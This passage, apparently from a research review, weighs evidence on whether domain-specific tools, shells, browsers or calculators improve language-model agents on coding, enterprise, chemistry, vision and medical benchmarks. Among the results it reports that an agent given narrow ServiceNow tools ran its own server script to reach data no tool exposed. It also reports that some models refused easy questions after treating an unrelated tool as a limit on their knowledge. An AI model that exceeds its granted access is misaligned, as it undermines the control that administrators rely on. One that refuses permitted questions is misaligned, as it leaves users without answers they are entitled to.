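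But even without the extra tools, the agent had domain software in every condition. It could use IfcOpenShell, an open-source Python library that reads IFC files, which Hellin and colleagues think is probably well represented in the models' training data. The hand-made tools were shortcuts for operations the agent could already carry out with the library, and they gave it no new data. The study is good evidence that a capable model doesn't need shortcuts to software it knows how to use, but it doesn't show that the model could manage without the software.

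Plain code was also "enough" only in that the tools didn't improve on it, since an agent that gets 56% of its answers right is still unreliable. On questions asking for a recorded property, GLM 4.7 did worse when the answer concerned materials, getting 42% right, because it often missed records several layers down. The study used only one family of models and ran each condition once.

### Software engineering: from special commands to a bare shell

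This argument has run longest in software engineering. SWE-bench, the field's main benchmark, consists of problems that users reported in open-source projects. The agent must change the project's code so that a set of tests passes.

In 2024, special tools helped a lot. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models, like human programmers, need an interface designed for them. They gave GPT-4 Turbo commands for viewing a file 100 lines at a time, searching with at most 50 results, and replacing a range of lines. The software rejected any edit that broke the syntax and showed the model the updated file after each edit.

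SWE-agent solved 18.0% of 300 problems, 7 points more than the same model with only a shell, which solved 11.0%. The 10.7-point gain in the paper's introduction uses a weaker baseline, a shell agent with no worked example in its prompt, which solved 7.3%. SWE-agent solved 16.3% without a worked example, so the gain is 9 points when neither agent has one.

Even then, a badly designed search command was worse than none. One version showed matches one at a time, as many text editors do. The agent tended to look through every match, which could use up its budget, and it solved only 12.0% of the problems, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search command.

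The SWE-agent team later released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and a shell as its only tool. SWE-bench now uses it to compare language models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solves 97.0% of them with mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are so near the ceiling. The 2024 scores aren't strictly comparable because they are for a different set of problems. But both shell agents had the same basic tool, so most of the improvement must come from the models.

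Vals AI tested two models in mini-SWE-agent and in commercial coding agents, which have more elaborate software around the model. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of the problems in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% in Factory. The commercial agents did no better on longer tasks either. On the 42 problems that would take a person one to four hours, GPT-5.5 solved about half in all three agents.

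These comparisons may overstate the bare shell's advantage, because the model may have done less reasoning in Claude Code. Claude Code cost $0.67 per problem, against $1.92 for mini-SWE-agent, and finished in about a quarter of the time. Still, the scores show that a strong model can do very well on these problems without special commands.

In *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), Xia, Wang and colleagues found that specialised tools can still help if the agent makes them itself. Their agent starts with mini-SWE-agent's shell. After every step, the software prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would be useful, and the model can write one as a script. One such script edits files and prints a warning if the text to be replaced isn't there, whereas the standard shell command, `sed`, reports success even when it has changed nothing. For another problem, the agent wrote a program to read files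 in MARC, a format for library catalogues.

On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the scores of four models by 3 to 5 points over mini-SWE-agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 going from 70.6% to 75.4%. Xia and colleagues took the mini-SWE-agent scores from earlier runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems, the same model solved 45.8% with tools of its own and 43.6% with SWE-agent's hand-made commands, a difference too small to show which is better.

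However, making tools requires a capable model. The score of GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model, fell from 44% to 14% on a sample of 50 problems. The model failed to identify what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop, much as GLM 4.5 Air did with the tools for building models.

General tools suit software unusually well because the agent can read the whole project and run the code to see whether a change works. Models have also seen many examples of shell use in training. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of command-line tools with tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, notes that the shell's advantage in accuracy is shrinking as descriptions of MCP tools appear in training data. Even in software, agents with domain-specific tools have done better than agents with a shell at repairing Android builds.

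### Office software and narrow tools

A shell also does well outside software engineering. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 729 tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software projects and ERPNext for company records. The tasks included creating a record, finding the right group of records and updating a field. One agent had a shell for sending requests to each system's programming interface (API), another had ready-made MCP tools, each for a particular operation, and a third used a browser.

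With four leading models, the shell agent completed 72.7% to 78.7% of the tasks, while the agent with MCP tools completed 32.9% to 39.2%. Much of this gap arose because the ServiceNow tools could not do 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, such as ordering an item from the catalogue. Bechard and colleagues used popular open-source tools and did not try to add the missing functions.

On the 444 tasks of types that all three agents could in principle do, the gap shrank from 35–40 points to 15–22. Much of the remaining gap came from tools that were too narrow. A tool for reporting an IT problem might accept only a few fields, although the API behind it accepts dozens. The strict arguments that keep an agent from requesting the wrong electricity price can also keep it from doing what the task requires.

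Bechard and colleagues also built an agent with a single tool, `api_call`, which can send any request to the system's API. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 73.5% of the tasks, slightly more than the shell agent's 72.7%, at about a quarter of the cost. A structured tool can therefore work as well as a shell if it lets the model do enough. The browser agent was roughly as accurate as the shell agent with three of the four models, but usually cost several times more.

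The result depends heavily on how good the ready-made tools are. In TheMCPCompany, another benchmark of workplace tasks, agents with exactly the right tools did better than an agent with a browser. Bechard and colleagues also used fairly simple tasks, most of which needed only a few API calls in one system.

Companies may prefer narrow tools for reasons other than accuracy. An administrator can grant permission for each tool separately and keep a clear record of its use, whereas a shell usually gives the agent all its access at once. But narrow tools don't fully restrict the agent. In 12 of the ServiceNow tasks, the agent with MCP tools created and ran a script on the server to reach data that no tool exposed.

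### Where code and browsing fall short

General tools can replace a domain tool only if they give the agent access to the same data and methods, which they don't for some tasks.

Sometimes an agent can't reach the data it needs. OpenHands-Versa failed one GAIA question because the answer was in an online dictionary that blocked the agent with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. The problem is more serious with subscription databases and hospital records, which an agent can't open without a password, however well it writes code. A domain tool often helps simply because someone has already arranged access.

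Some methods are also too hard for an agent to write during a task. It could download a trained reaction predictor if someone had published one, but could hardly build its own. Python and web search also gave ChemCrow almost no help in naming molecules.

Other tasks depend on a graphical interface. ServiceNow lets an administrator temporarily act as another user, but the feature relies on browser cookies. The shell agent found what looked like the right address and got a success response, but nothing had changed. It failed all ten such tasks, while a browser agent needed only two clicks. ServiceNow's drag-and-drop workflow editor has no public API.

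A browser solves these problems, so they count only against using code alone. On ServiceNow, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shell agent completed 55 tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent completed 51 that the shell agent failed. Choosing the better agent for each task would have given 89.1%. But when Bechard and colleagues gave one agent both tools, it completed only 72.1%, slightly less than with either tool alone, and it often used the browser where code would have been quicker. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 did benefit from having both, completing 83.0% of tasks, compared with 79.1% with the shell alone and 77.6% with the browser alone. Neither tool would help with a desktop program that has only a graphical interface, and OpenHands-Versa can't watch local video files.

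An agent may not find the data it needs even when that data is available. ERCOT's historical prices are public, for example, yet domain tools still helped on the difficult energy tasks that Akinpelu and colleagues set. It is unclear whether the baseline there included both web search and code. If it did, the gain is strong evidence that general tools are not enough.

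## The case that the limit is using tools, not having them

If agents are limited by how well they use tools, as the third view holds, a tool raises accuracy only if it prevents more errors than the calling procedure introduces. Yu and colleagues suspected such errors when their chemistry agent lost points on exam questions, but they didn't measure them directly.

### Splitting the gain into three parts

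A 2026 experiment did measure this. It tested GPT-4.1-mini and two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B, on 500 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Each problem appeared in its original form and in four versions with distracting sentences added, for example about another person who sold the same goods. The only tool was a calculator.

Each model was tested under four conditions, each differing from the previous one by a single change. The accuracies are for GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over all five versions.

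| Condition | What the model gets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | Instructions to reason step by step, no tool | 90.72% |
| Agent format | An agent's style of prompt and answer, still no tool | 86.76% |
| Dummy tool | A calculator that it has to call but that calculates nothing | 48.84% |
| Working tool | A calculator that works | 76.60% |

The differences between neighbouring rows split the gain into three effects. The format effect is the change from writing in an agent's style, 86.76 − 90.72 = −3.96 points. The protocol effect is the change from having to go through the calling procedure, 48.84 − 86.76 = −37.92 points. The execution effect is what the calculator's results add, 76.60 − 48.84 = +27.76 points. Together they make up the whole gain:

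gain = −3.96 − 37.92 + 27.76 = −14.12 points.

GPT-4.1-mini did 14 points worse with a working calculator than with no tool. The researchers repeated the test on HotPotQA, with a tool that retrieves evidence.

| Benchmark and model | Format | Protocol | Execution | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
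| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| HotPotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.79 | +1.57 | −0.62 |
| HotPotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
| HotPotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |

The gain is negative in all six rows, but on HotPotQA it is close to zero for the two stronger models. The researchers think this is because arithmetic steps depend on earlier ones, so one bad step ruins the answer, while a model can often recover from a poor search by using other evidence or its own knowledge.

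The 38-point protocol effect on GSM8K is probably overstated. The agent was instructed to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to do any itself. A model that follows those instructions can't reach the answer with a dummy calculator, so some of the 38 points are lost only because the calculator doesn't work, and a working one recovers them. This makes the split between protocol and execution uncertain, but it doesn't affect the total, which compares a working calculator with none.

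The prompts may account for part of the total, though. For plain reasoning, the model had to write out its working before it answered, while the agent's final reply gave the answer first and a brief explanation after it, which is a worse way to do arithmetic. The agent might have lost less with a better prompt.

In a further condition, the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever the model typed in. GPT-4.1-mini still got only 82.2% right, 8.5 points below its score without tools. It often reported a different answer from the one the calculator gave it, which no improvement to the calculator could fix. The two Qwen models made better use of the perfect calculator, but they scored only 2 to 4 points higher than with plain reasoning.

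The distracting sentences don't explain the losses. On the original problems alone, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 75.4% when it had the calculator, slightly more than the average drop over all versions.

### When the model can already do the job

Most of the 28-point execution effect came from problems that GPT-4.1-mini could solve without the calculator. In 780 of the 2,500 runs, the model was right with the working calculator but wrong with the dummy. It had solved 744 of those 780 by plain reasoning, a share of 95.4% that the researchers call the capability overlap. The calculator supplied something the model lacked in only 36 runs.

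The published error counts also allow a rough estimate of how many answers the agent fixed and broke relative to plain reasoning. It fixed about 55 of the 232 wrong answers, or 24%, and broke about 408 of the 2,268 right ones, or 18%. In the formula from the start of the report, that gives

gain = 0.24 × 9.3 − 0.18 × 90.7 ≈ 2.2 − 16.3 ≈ −14 points.

The calculator corrected a larger share of the model's wrong answers than it made wrong of its right ones, but the model had about ten times as many right answers to begin with. School arithmetic is about the least favourable test of a calculator one could choose, because the model already gets 91% of the questions right without it.

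The overlap can be much smaller for domain tools. When Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name molecules, it got none right without tools, so there was no overlap and using tools could not make a correct answer wrong. Any harm from tool use was far too small to cancel the gain. Large gains in chemistry are therefore consistent with losses on school arithmetic.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found the same pattern with newer models. They gave each model every GSM8K problem eight times without tools, and called a problem simple for that model if it was right at least half the time. Then they let the model decide whether to use tools. Across six commercial and large open models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on simple problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on the rest.

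Some of both shifts would have happened without any tools. A problem that a model solved more often than usual by luck is likely to be put in the simple group and score lower the next time, and the reverse holds for the hard group. Zeng and colleagues could have estimated this effect by rerunning the problems without tools and comparing the scores. The hard group's 30-point rise is probably too large to be all luck, but the simple group's 7-point loss might be mostly luck.

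Two other benchmarks support this. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that tools helped most when the model needed them, and were often redundant or harmful when it didn't. In *TIDE-Bench* (2026), the average gain was largest on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts that models often lack. The gain on HotPotQA was fairly small, although tools added more text there than on any other dataset.

### A gate that asks for another try

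If the calling procedure causes the errors, better control of it should correct some of them. G-STEP, which comes from the same work as the three-part split, applies this idea with a small classifier that runs beside the agent and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When the agent is about to submit an answer, the classifier estimates the probability that it should continue, using features such as the agent's reasoning and the last tool output. If the estimate is 5% or more, the software prompts the agent to check its evidence and call the tool again. In a second version, the agent must also explain what it will do differently.

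G-STEP worked best for the weakest model. On a held-out half of the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 69.1%, and to 74.9% when it also had to give an explanation, which closed about three quarters of the gap to plain reasoning. The better version closed 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and only 5% for GPT-4.1-mini. More of Qwen3-32B's errors came from the agent format, which further calls can't fix. On HotPotQA, G-STEP raised Qwen3-4B's score by less than 2 points and didn't improve Qwen3-32B's.

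No model scored higher with tools than it did without them. The gate can only send an agent back to use tools more, but the overlap figures suggest that the agent often should not have used the calculator at all. The gate also learned from problems of the same kind with known answers, so a developer would need new examples to use it for something like electricity prices.

### Knowing when to call

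An agent that called tools only when it needed them would avoid most of this downside, but in tests so far, models have been poor at judging when they need one. The six models in Zeng and colleagues' comparison called tools almost as often on simple problems (0.53 times per problem) as on hard ones (0.58). *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B called a calculator it didn't need in 38.2% of arithmetic cases. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same model's more common error was failing to search when it should have, which happened in 17.9% of cases.

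Training may be part of the reason. Zeng and colleagues trained a model with a reward that depended only on the final answer, and it made more tool calls as training went on because the reward didn't penalize unnecessary ones. When they also rewarded efficiency, unnecessary calls fell by about two thirds in a 7-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy. This fix changes the model's weights, so it isn't available to someone who only adds tools to a finished model.

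Developers can also push a model to make tool calls it doesn't need. In *Help or Hurdle?*, Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025) connected six commercial models to 30 sets of tools through the Model Context Protocol and told them to use the tools on standard tests of reading, reasoning and programming. Performance fell by 9.5% on average, and the models had to read between 3 and 237 times as much text. Most of these tests were designed for models without tools, and Song and colleagues counted only the runs in which the model made a call. The result is a fair measure of the harm from unnecessary tool use, but it is weak evidence about agents that need their tools. Despite the average decline, GPT-4's score on a set of difficult mathematics problems rose from 39% to 65%.

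A tool can lower accuracy even when the agent never calls it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models got 98.2% right without tools, but 63.5% when they were given a related tool that couldn't answer the questions, such as one for looking up astronomical data.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. In one case, it had correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, but once it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. The model seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss.

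This problem varies widely between models and is fairly easy to reduce. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected. For the other four, a short instruction that tools are optional and don't limit the model's general knowledge raised the score by 28 to 46 points. But the instruction also lowered GPT-OSS 20B's tool use on questions that needed the tool, from 94% to 72%. All six models are well behind the current best, and each had only one tool, so the effect may be a different size in a modern agent with dozens. The result is still a reason to test an agent on ordinary questions after adding a specialised tool.

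Agents also make errors when choosing among many tools. Du and colleagues traced a good part of the failures on InfoMosaic-Bench to agents picking the wrong tool or calling a tool incorrectly.

### Agents that look at images

The arithmetic experiments don't settle whether tools help a model more on tasks that seem to require them. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, that answer questions about images. Both can write code to crop or enlarge an image or do a calculation, then continue with the result. They don't always use this ability sensibly. Asked what a glove in a photograph was made of, one agent wrote code that only displayed the same photograph again.

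Guo and colleagues compared each agent with two alternatives. The Tool-Free Agent is the same model instructed not to write code. The Pure-Text Reasoner is a separate model trained on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's, but with the tool calls removed. Across 15 benchmarks covering photographs, printed text, charts and mathematics, 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were also solved by at least one of the two alternatives. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

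These overlaps are weaker evidence than they look. Thyme called a tool on only about 800 questions, while DeepEyesV2 called one on about 28,000 from the same benchmarks. Most of Thyme's "tool-enabled" answers involved no tool, so unsurprisingly a version without tools gave the same ones. DeepEyesV2's 93.2% overlap allows two tool-free attempts at each problem. Across the benchmarks combined, the Tool-Free Agent alone missed about 15% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools.

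But the Tool-Free Agent also solved many questions that DeepEyesV2 missed. Of the questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, 9.3% were answered correctly only by DeepEyesV2 and 9.4% only by the Tool-Free Agent. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. The net gain over the Tool-Free Agent was therefore roughly zero for both agents.

On MathVision, a harder benchmark of competition problems with diagrams, DeepEyesV2 scored 28.4% with tools and 28.5% without. Of the problems it solved with tools, 25.7% were ones that neither alternative solved. That share is weak evidence that tools matter more on hard problems, because the tools, or chance, again changed which problems DeepEyesV2 solved without increasing the number.

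In another test, Guo and colleagues let DeepEyesV2 write its tool calls but replaced the results with blanks. Its scores on most benchmarks barely changed. On ChartQA, for example, it got 87.1% with blank results and 88.1% with real ones. The largest drop was about 4 points, on MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams. The agent had learned to write tool calls but mostly did not depend on the results.

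This is good evidence that an agent can call a tool and answer correctly without the tool having helped. It is weaker evidence about adding tools to a general-purpose model, because developers had trained both agents to use these particular tools. Both agents are also small, and their tools mostly let them look again at an image they already had.

A newer study reached the opposite result with different tools and no retraining. In *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tools that locate objects, read text, estimate depth, search the web and run code. The tools raised average accuracy on 22 image benchmarks by 9.7 to 12.6 points over the same models without tools. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the eight, went from 60.3% to 70.2%.

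Yet the study also supports the view that using tools is the hard part. It compared several ways of connecting the same model to tools, and these are the averages for GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model than Astra:

| Software around the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no tools) | 45.8% |
| Codex | 43.8% |
| Visual Sketchpad | 45.6% |
| OpenVLHarness | 56.5% |

With Codex and Visual Sketchpad, tools left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. OpenVLHarness converts raw tool output into a form the model can read, so an object detector returns a labelled picture and a short description instead of a long string of coordinates. It also stores each result under a name, so the model can pass it to a later tool without copying it out. For instance, to find how far away cabinets are, the agent can combine their outlines from one tool with the depth map from another in a few lines of code.

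The four rows don't isolate the effect of this design, because the systems also offer different tools, and part of OpenVLHarness's lead must come from what its tools can do. On FSCD-147, which involves locating objects in an image, Luna went from 4.2% to 25.7%. On RealWorldQA, a set of everyday questions about photographs, Luna already answered most questions correctly and went from 80.7% to 80.8%. The gains are largest where the overlap is small, as expected from the arithmetic experiment. Zhou and colleagues add that well-designed software can keep the drawbacks of tool use small enough for those gains to show.

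### Removing tools one at a time

Averages over a whole set of tools can hide the fact that one tool does all the work. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, propose a way to find out which tools an agent could do without. They define the marginal tool utility of a call as the change it makes to the agent's chance of solving the task:

Δᵢ = P(solved, given calls 1 to i) − P(solved, given calls 1 to i − 1).

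A call is useful if it raises the agent's chance of success, meaning Δ is above zero. An agent's tool efficiency is the share of its calls that are useful. Measuring Δ exactly would mean restarting the agent many times before and after every call, so Iskandar and Gamez instead asked GPT-5.4 to read the record and judge whether each call had raised the chance of success. They rated a tool useful overall if GPT-5.4 judged most of its calls useful.

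Iskandar and Gamez tested this on 25 tasks in which an agent had to find and fix a fault in a piece of software. The agent always had a shell and tools for searching and editing files. By default it could also read the software's logs, the developers' chat, and their tickets and specifications. They removed the chat and tickets, and then the logs as well. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

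| Extra sources | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and tickets | 8 | 9 |
| Logs only | 9 | 9 |
| None | 6 | 5 |

The judge's ratings matched these results. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it rated 52 of 79 log calls useful, but only 7 of 49 chat calls and 23 of 76 ticket calls. Without the chat and tickets, the agent made 87 calls to the extra sources instead of 204 and solved about as many tasks. Here the unnecessary tools wasted effort but had no visible effect on accuracy, unlike the calculator in the arithmetic experiment. Capable models may be better at ignoring what they don't need, though 25 tasks are too few to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

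Counting useful calls is a crude way to rate a tool. A tool whose first call reveals the cause of a fault, and whose next three calls return nothing, would count as useless. The judge's ratings also don't show whether the agent would have found the same information elsewhere. The judge rated 23 calls to the tickets as useful, but the agent did no worse without them. Removing the tool and running the agent again, as Iskandar and Gamez did, is slower but measures the tool's effect directly.

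The logs are also evidence against the strongest form of the third view. Agents that already had a shell and the full source code scored higher with the logs, by three tasks for one model and four for the other (12 and 16 percentage points). Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, although Iskandar and Gamez ran each set of tasks twice and got consistent scores. A real benefit is plausible because logs record what the software did when it failed, and an agent can't always work that out from the code.

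## Structured tools against web search and calculators

An agent can find many facts with a web search and do sums with a calculator or a few lines of Python. A structured tool is worth adding only if it does something these general tools can't, or does the same job more reliably. Researchers have compared both kinds of tool for lookup, where the agent needs an existing record, and for computation, where it has to produce a number that nobody has written down.

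### Looking up facts about places, videos, medicine and companies

Du and colleagues built InfoMosaic-Bench to test how well agents look things up with domain tools. It has 621 tasks and 77 tools, which the agents call through MCP. One task is to find a YouTube video from September 2025 that lasts about 2 minutes 36 seconds, comes from a channel with over 1.7 million subscribers, and has a popular comment mentioning both an earthquake and a "baby scene". YouTube's own data contain all these details, but a search engine is unlikely to find the video from them.

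The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5 got right with only web search and with the tools for each field.

| Field | Tasks | Web search only | Domain tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 100 | 36.00 | 46.00 | +10.00 |
| Maps | 135 | 32.59 | 40.00 | +7.41 |
| Web | 100 | 29.00 | 32.00 | +3.00 |
| Several fields at once | 103 | 41.75 | 39.81 | −1.94 |
| Finance | 100 | 41.00 | 30.00 | −9 or −11 |
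| Medicine and biology | 83 | 53.10 | 43.37 | −9.73 |
| All tasks | 621 | 38.18 | 38.61 | +0.43 |

The finance row has two figures because Du and colleagues report a fall of 9 points but list scores that are 11 points apart. Overall, the gains and losses almost cancel out, with a net gain of about three correct answers out of 621.

Du and colleagues attribute the gains on maps and video to data that web search can't reliably provide, such as distances between places or details of a video. Because the average gain from having the tools was tiny, they conclude that agents are limited by how they use them.

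Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. If we treat the two runs as independent, the change in each of the four specialised fields has a margin of error of 11 to 15 points, so any of these changes could be due to chance. The pattern was also different for GLM-4.5, the other model in the comparison, which gained 7 points in medicine, where GPT-5 lost almost 10, and only 1 point on video. In the web category, the "domain tools" were a web search and a page reader, both general tools.

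A bigger problem is that the domain tools replaced web search in each single field. In one finance task, the agent must identify a technology company based in Austin, Texas, that made a profit in the first quarter of 2025 and a loss in the second, and that meets further conditions on revenue and share price. The finance tools can return a company's accounts once the agent has its name or ticker symbol, but none of the tools Du and colleagues list can find companies by location. Without web search, the agent has to recall candidates from memory. Some of the loss of accuracy in finance may therefore come from removing web search.

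Across maps, video, medicine and finance, GPT-5 did about as well with a small set of domain tools as with web search, getting about 166 of 418 tasks right with the tools and 165 with search. But few developers have to choose between the two. They usually want to know whether adding domain tools helps an agent that can already search.

Only the 103 tasks that span several fields come close to testing this, because the agents had all the tools together on those tasks. With all the tools, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5 each got two fewer tasks right than with web search alone. Neither model showed a gain, but the margin of error for GPT-5 is about 13 points, so a useful gain or a substantial loss is still possible.

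The choice of tasks also affects the comparison, this time in favour of the domain tools. Du and colleagues had an agent write each question from facts it had gathered with the domain tools. Another agent then tried to answer it by web search, and the question was rewritten until the search failed. When Du and colleagues tested this procedure, accuracy was 45.1% on questions that hadn't gone through it and 31.3% on those that had. GPT-5 still solved 38% of the final tasks by web search, but the procedure must have lowered that score.

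The benchmark puts the domain tools at a disadvantage by testing them without web search, but it also excludes the questions web search can answer, which puts web search at a disadvantage. We don't know how large either effect is, so the 0.43-point gain is a poor estimate of what these tools would add to an ordinary agent.

### Questions that need both a database and the web

Some questions need both kinds of tool. Suppose a company wants to know how much it spent last quarter with a battery maker whose workers are on strike in Rotterdam. The news identifies the battery maker, but only the company's own purchase records show the spending.

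*Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) presents 380 questions of this type. The researchers had an agent try each question with only web search and again with only SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and they discarded any question it solved either way. An agent with only one of these tools should therefore score close to zero, so almost all the accuracy of an agent with both counts as a gain. This gain is weak evidence of how much having both tools would help on ordinary questions, many of which need only one.

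GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in the tests, answered 49% of the questions correctly on average over eight attempts, but its success varied with how it had to combine the tools. It did best on questions where it could search the web and the database separately and pick the one item that appeared in both sets of results, solving 93% of them at least once in eight attempts. When it had to find a fact on the web and use it to filter a database query, it solved only 62% at least once.

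In one common failure, the agent identifies the right company on the web but does not restrict the database query to that company. The database then returns a precise result for the wrong query, much as it would if an agent requested prices for Houston's load zone instead of its hub.

### Forecasting when machines will fail

Precise tools have produced much larger gains in computation. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on maintaining industrial equipment such as jet engines, bearings and lithium-ion batteries, with a benchmark of 99 scenarios and 39 tools. An agent might have to estimate how many more times a battery can be charged before it wears out, identify a fault from vibration data, or weigh the cost of a repair against that of a breakdown.

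Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, completed 80.8% of the 99 scenarios with the domain tools. When Li and colleagues withheld those tools, it completed 25% of the scenarios tested. Claude Code can write and run its own programs, so this is close to the most important comparison, general tools alone against general tools plus domain tools. Li and colleagues give the number of scenarios behind the 25% only in a supplement, but a 56-point gap would be well beyond chance even with only two dozen.

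However, the benchmark favours the tools. Experts ran every scenario with the tools before release and revised or rejected any that the tools couldn't solve. Li and colleagues also warn that the reference answers for the 40 scenarios about remaining life or type of fault come from the same algorithms that the tools use. An agent that wrote a different but equally sensible method could get a different answer and be marked wrong.

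The scoring also rewards a particular procedure. A forecast of remaining life counts as incomplete, even if it is accurate, unless the agent compares its predictions with known outcomes and reports the error. Some of the domain tools load the known outcomes and make the comparison, so an agent without them could fail on procedure. The domain tools probably help a great deal here, but the 56 points likely overstate how much.

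Li and colleagues also compared the tools with document retrieval, using 24 battery scenarios and the same model. One agent could call 17 battery tools. The other received the three most relevant passages from battery manuals and reports on the battery's measurements. Each agent attempted each scenario three times with an operator's loose wording, such as "Battery 5", and three times with the exact identifier, such as "B0005". The table gives the number of successful runs.

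| Wording of the question | Battery tools | Retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's wording | 58 of 72 (80.6%) | 35 of 72 (48.6%) |
| Exact identifier | 66 of 72 (91.7%) | 53 of 72 (73.6%) |

The three runs of each scenario gave nearly the same results, so the effective sample is 24 scenarios. With the operator's wording, the agent with tools solved 19 scenarios in all three runs, including all nine that the agent with documents solved consistently. That gap is too large to be luck, even in a sample of 24. With exact identifiers, the scores were 22 and 16, a difference that could be due to chance.

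The gap was widest in the five scenarios about remaining battery life. The agent with tools solved all five in every run, while the agent with documents solved only one in every run. A forecast for a particular battery has to be calculated from its measurements, but the agent with documents couldn't run code and was instructed to use only what it had retrieved. The experiment shows that reading is a poor substitute for calculating, but it doesn't test whether the agent could have done the calculation in Python.

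Li and colleagues also tested the forecasting methods separately, which gives some idea of what the agent would have had to write. They compared six methods on three batteries, with five forecasts per battery. The best method, a general forecasting model trained further on data from the other batteries, was wrong by 13.5 charging cycles on average. Fitting a straight line to the battery's declining capacity, which takes a few lines of Python, was wrong by 28.4 cycles.

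On two of the three batteries, though, the straight-line forecast was more accurate than the trained model. The straight line did badly overall because it was wrong by almost 72 cycles on the third battery, whose capacity sometimes recovers between charges. An agent that wrote its own straight-line forecast could easily get two good results and never discover the problem. A developer who has tested a method on many batteries can build what they learned into the tool.

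### Clinical calculators, retrieval and code

*Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* offers a more direct comparison with general tools. Dedicated calculators for medical formulas prevented more wrong answers than either retrieval or a code interpreter did.

*MedCalc-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of medical calculations, separates three main kinds of error: using the wrong formula, taking the wrong value from the patient's notes, and getting the arithmetic wrong. Even a dedicated calculator doesn't help much if the agent copies last year's blood pressure instead of today's.

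Retrieval helps with the formula and code helps with the arithmetic, so a fair test would compare the calculators with an agent that has both. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes the calculators as better than retrieval or code interpretation "alone", which doesn't settle how they compare with the two combined. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) tested MedRaC, an agent that retrieves information and runs calculations in Python. MedRaC raised the accuracy of several models without fine-tuning. Testing it against dedicated calculators on the same questions would show how much of the calculators' advantage remains.

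A dedicated calculator also reduces the amount of checking needed. In the same work, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6% when the researchers checked the formula, the patient's values and the arithmetic separately, because grading only the final number had hidden many mistakes. A calculator's formula needs checking only once, whereas a formula that a model writes afresh for each patient needs checking every time. The values that the agent enters into the calculator still need checking for every patient.

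### A plain calculator on web chores

A calculator that only does arithmetic is much less useful. In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 532 tedious tasks in simulated websites, such as adding up the comments on the top 40 posts of a forum. For 215 tasks that involve calculation, they also gave the agents the address of an online calculator and told them they could use it if needed.

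| Model | Without calculator | With calculator | Calculator uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2% | 47.4% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.0% | 33.0% | 118 |

Miyai and colleagues say the scores hardly changed mainly because the models rarely tried to use the calculator. That is true of GPT-5, which used it only twice, so most of its drop of about six tasks must be due to chance or to the extra instruction. But Claude used the calculator 118 times and gained nothing. Miyai and colleagues found that agents often used it for simple sums they could have done without it.

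GPT-5 made few arithmetic errors for the calculator to fix. When it averaged prices across more than 100 product categories, it was wrong only in the second decimal place. Most of its failures had other causes, such as answering before it had looked at all the pages, miscounting posts, or not sorting by date. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been a better test because it made noticeably more mistakes when adding or multiplying more than fifteen numbers, but the published results cover only GPT-5 and Claude.

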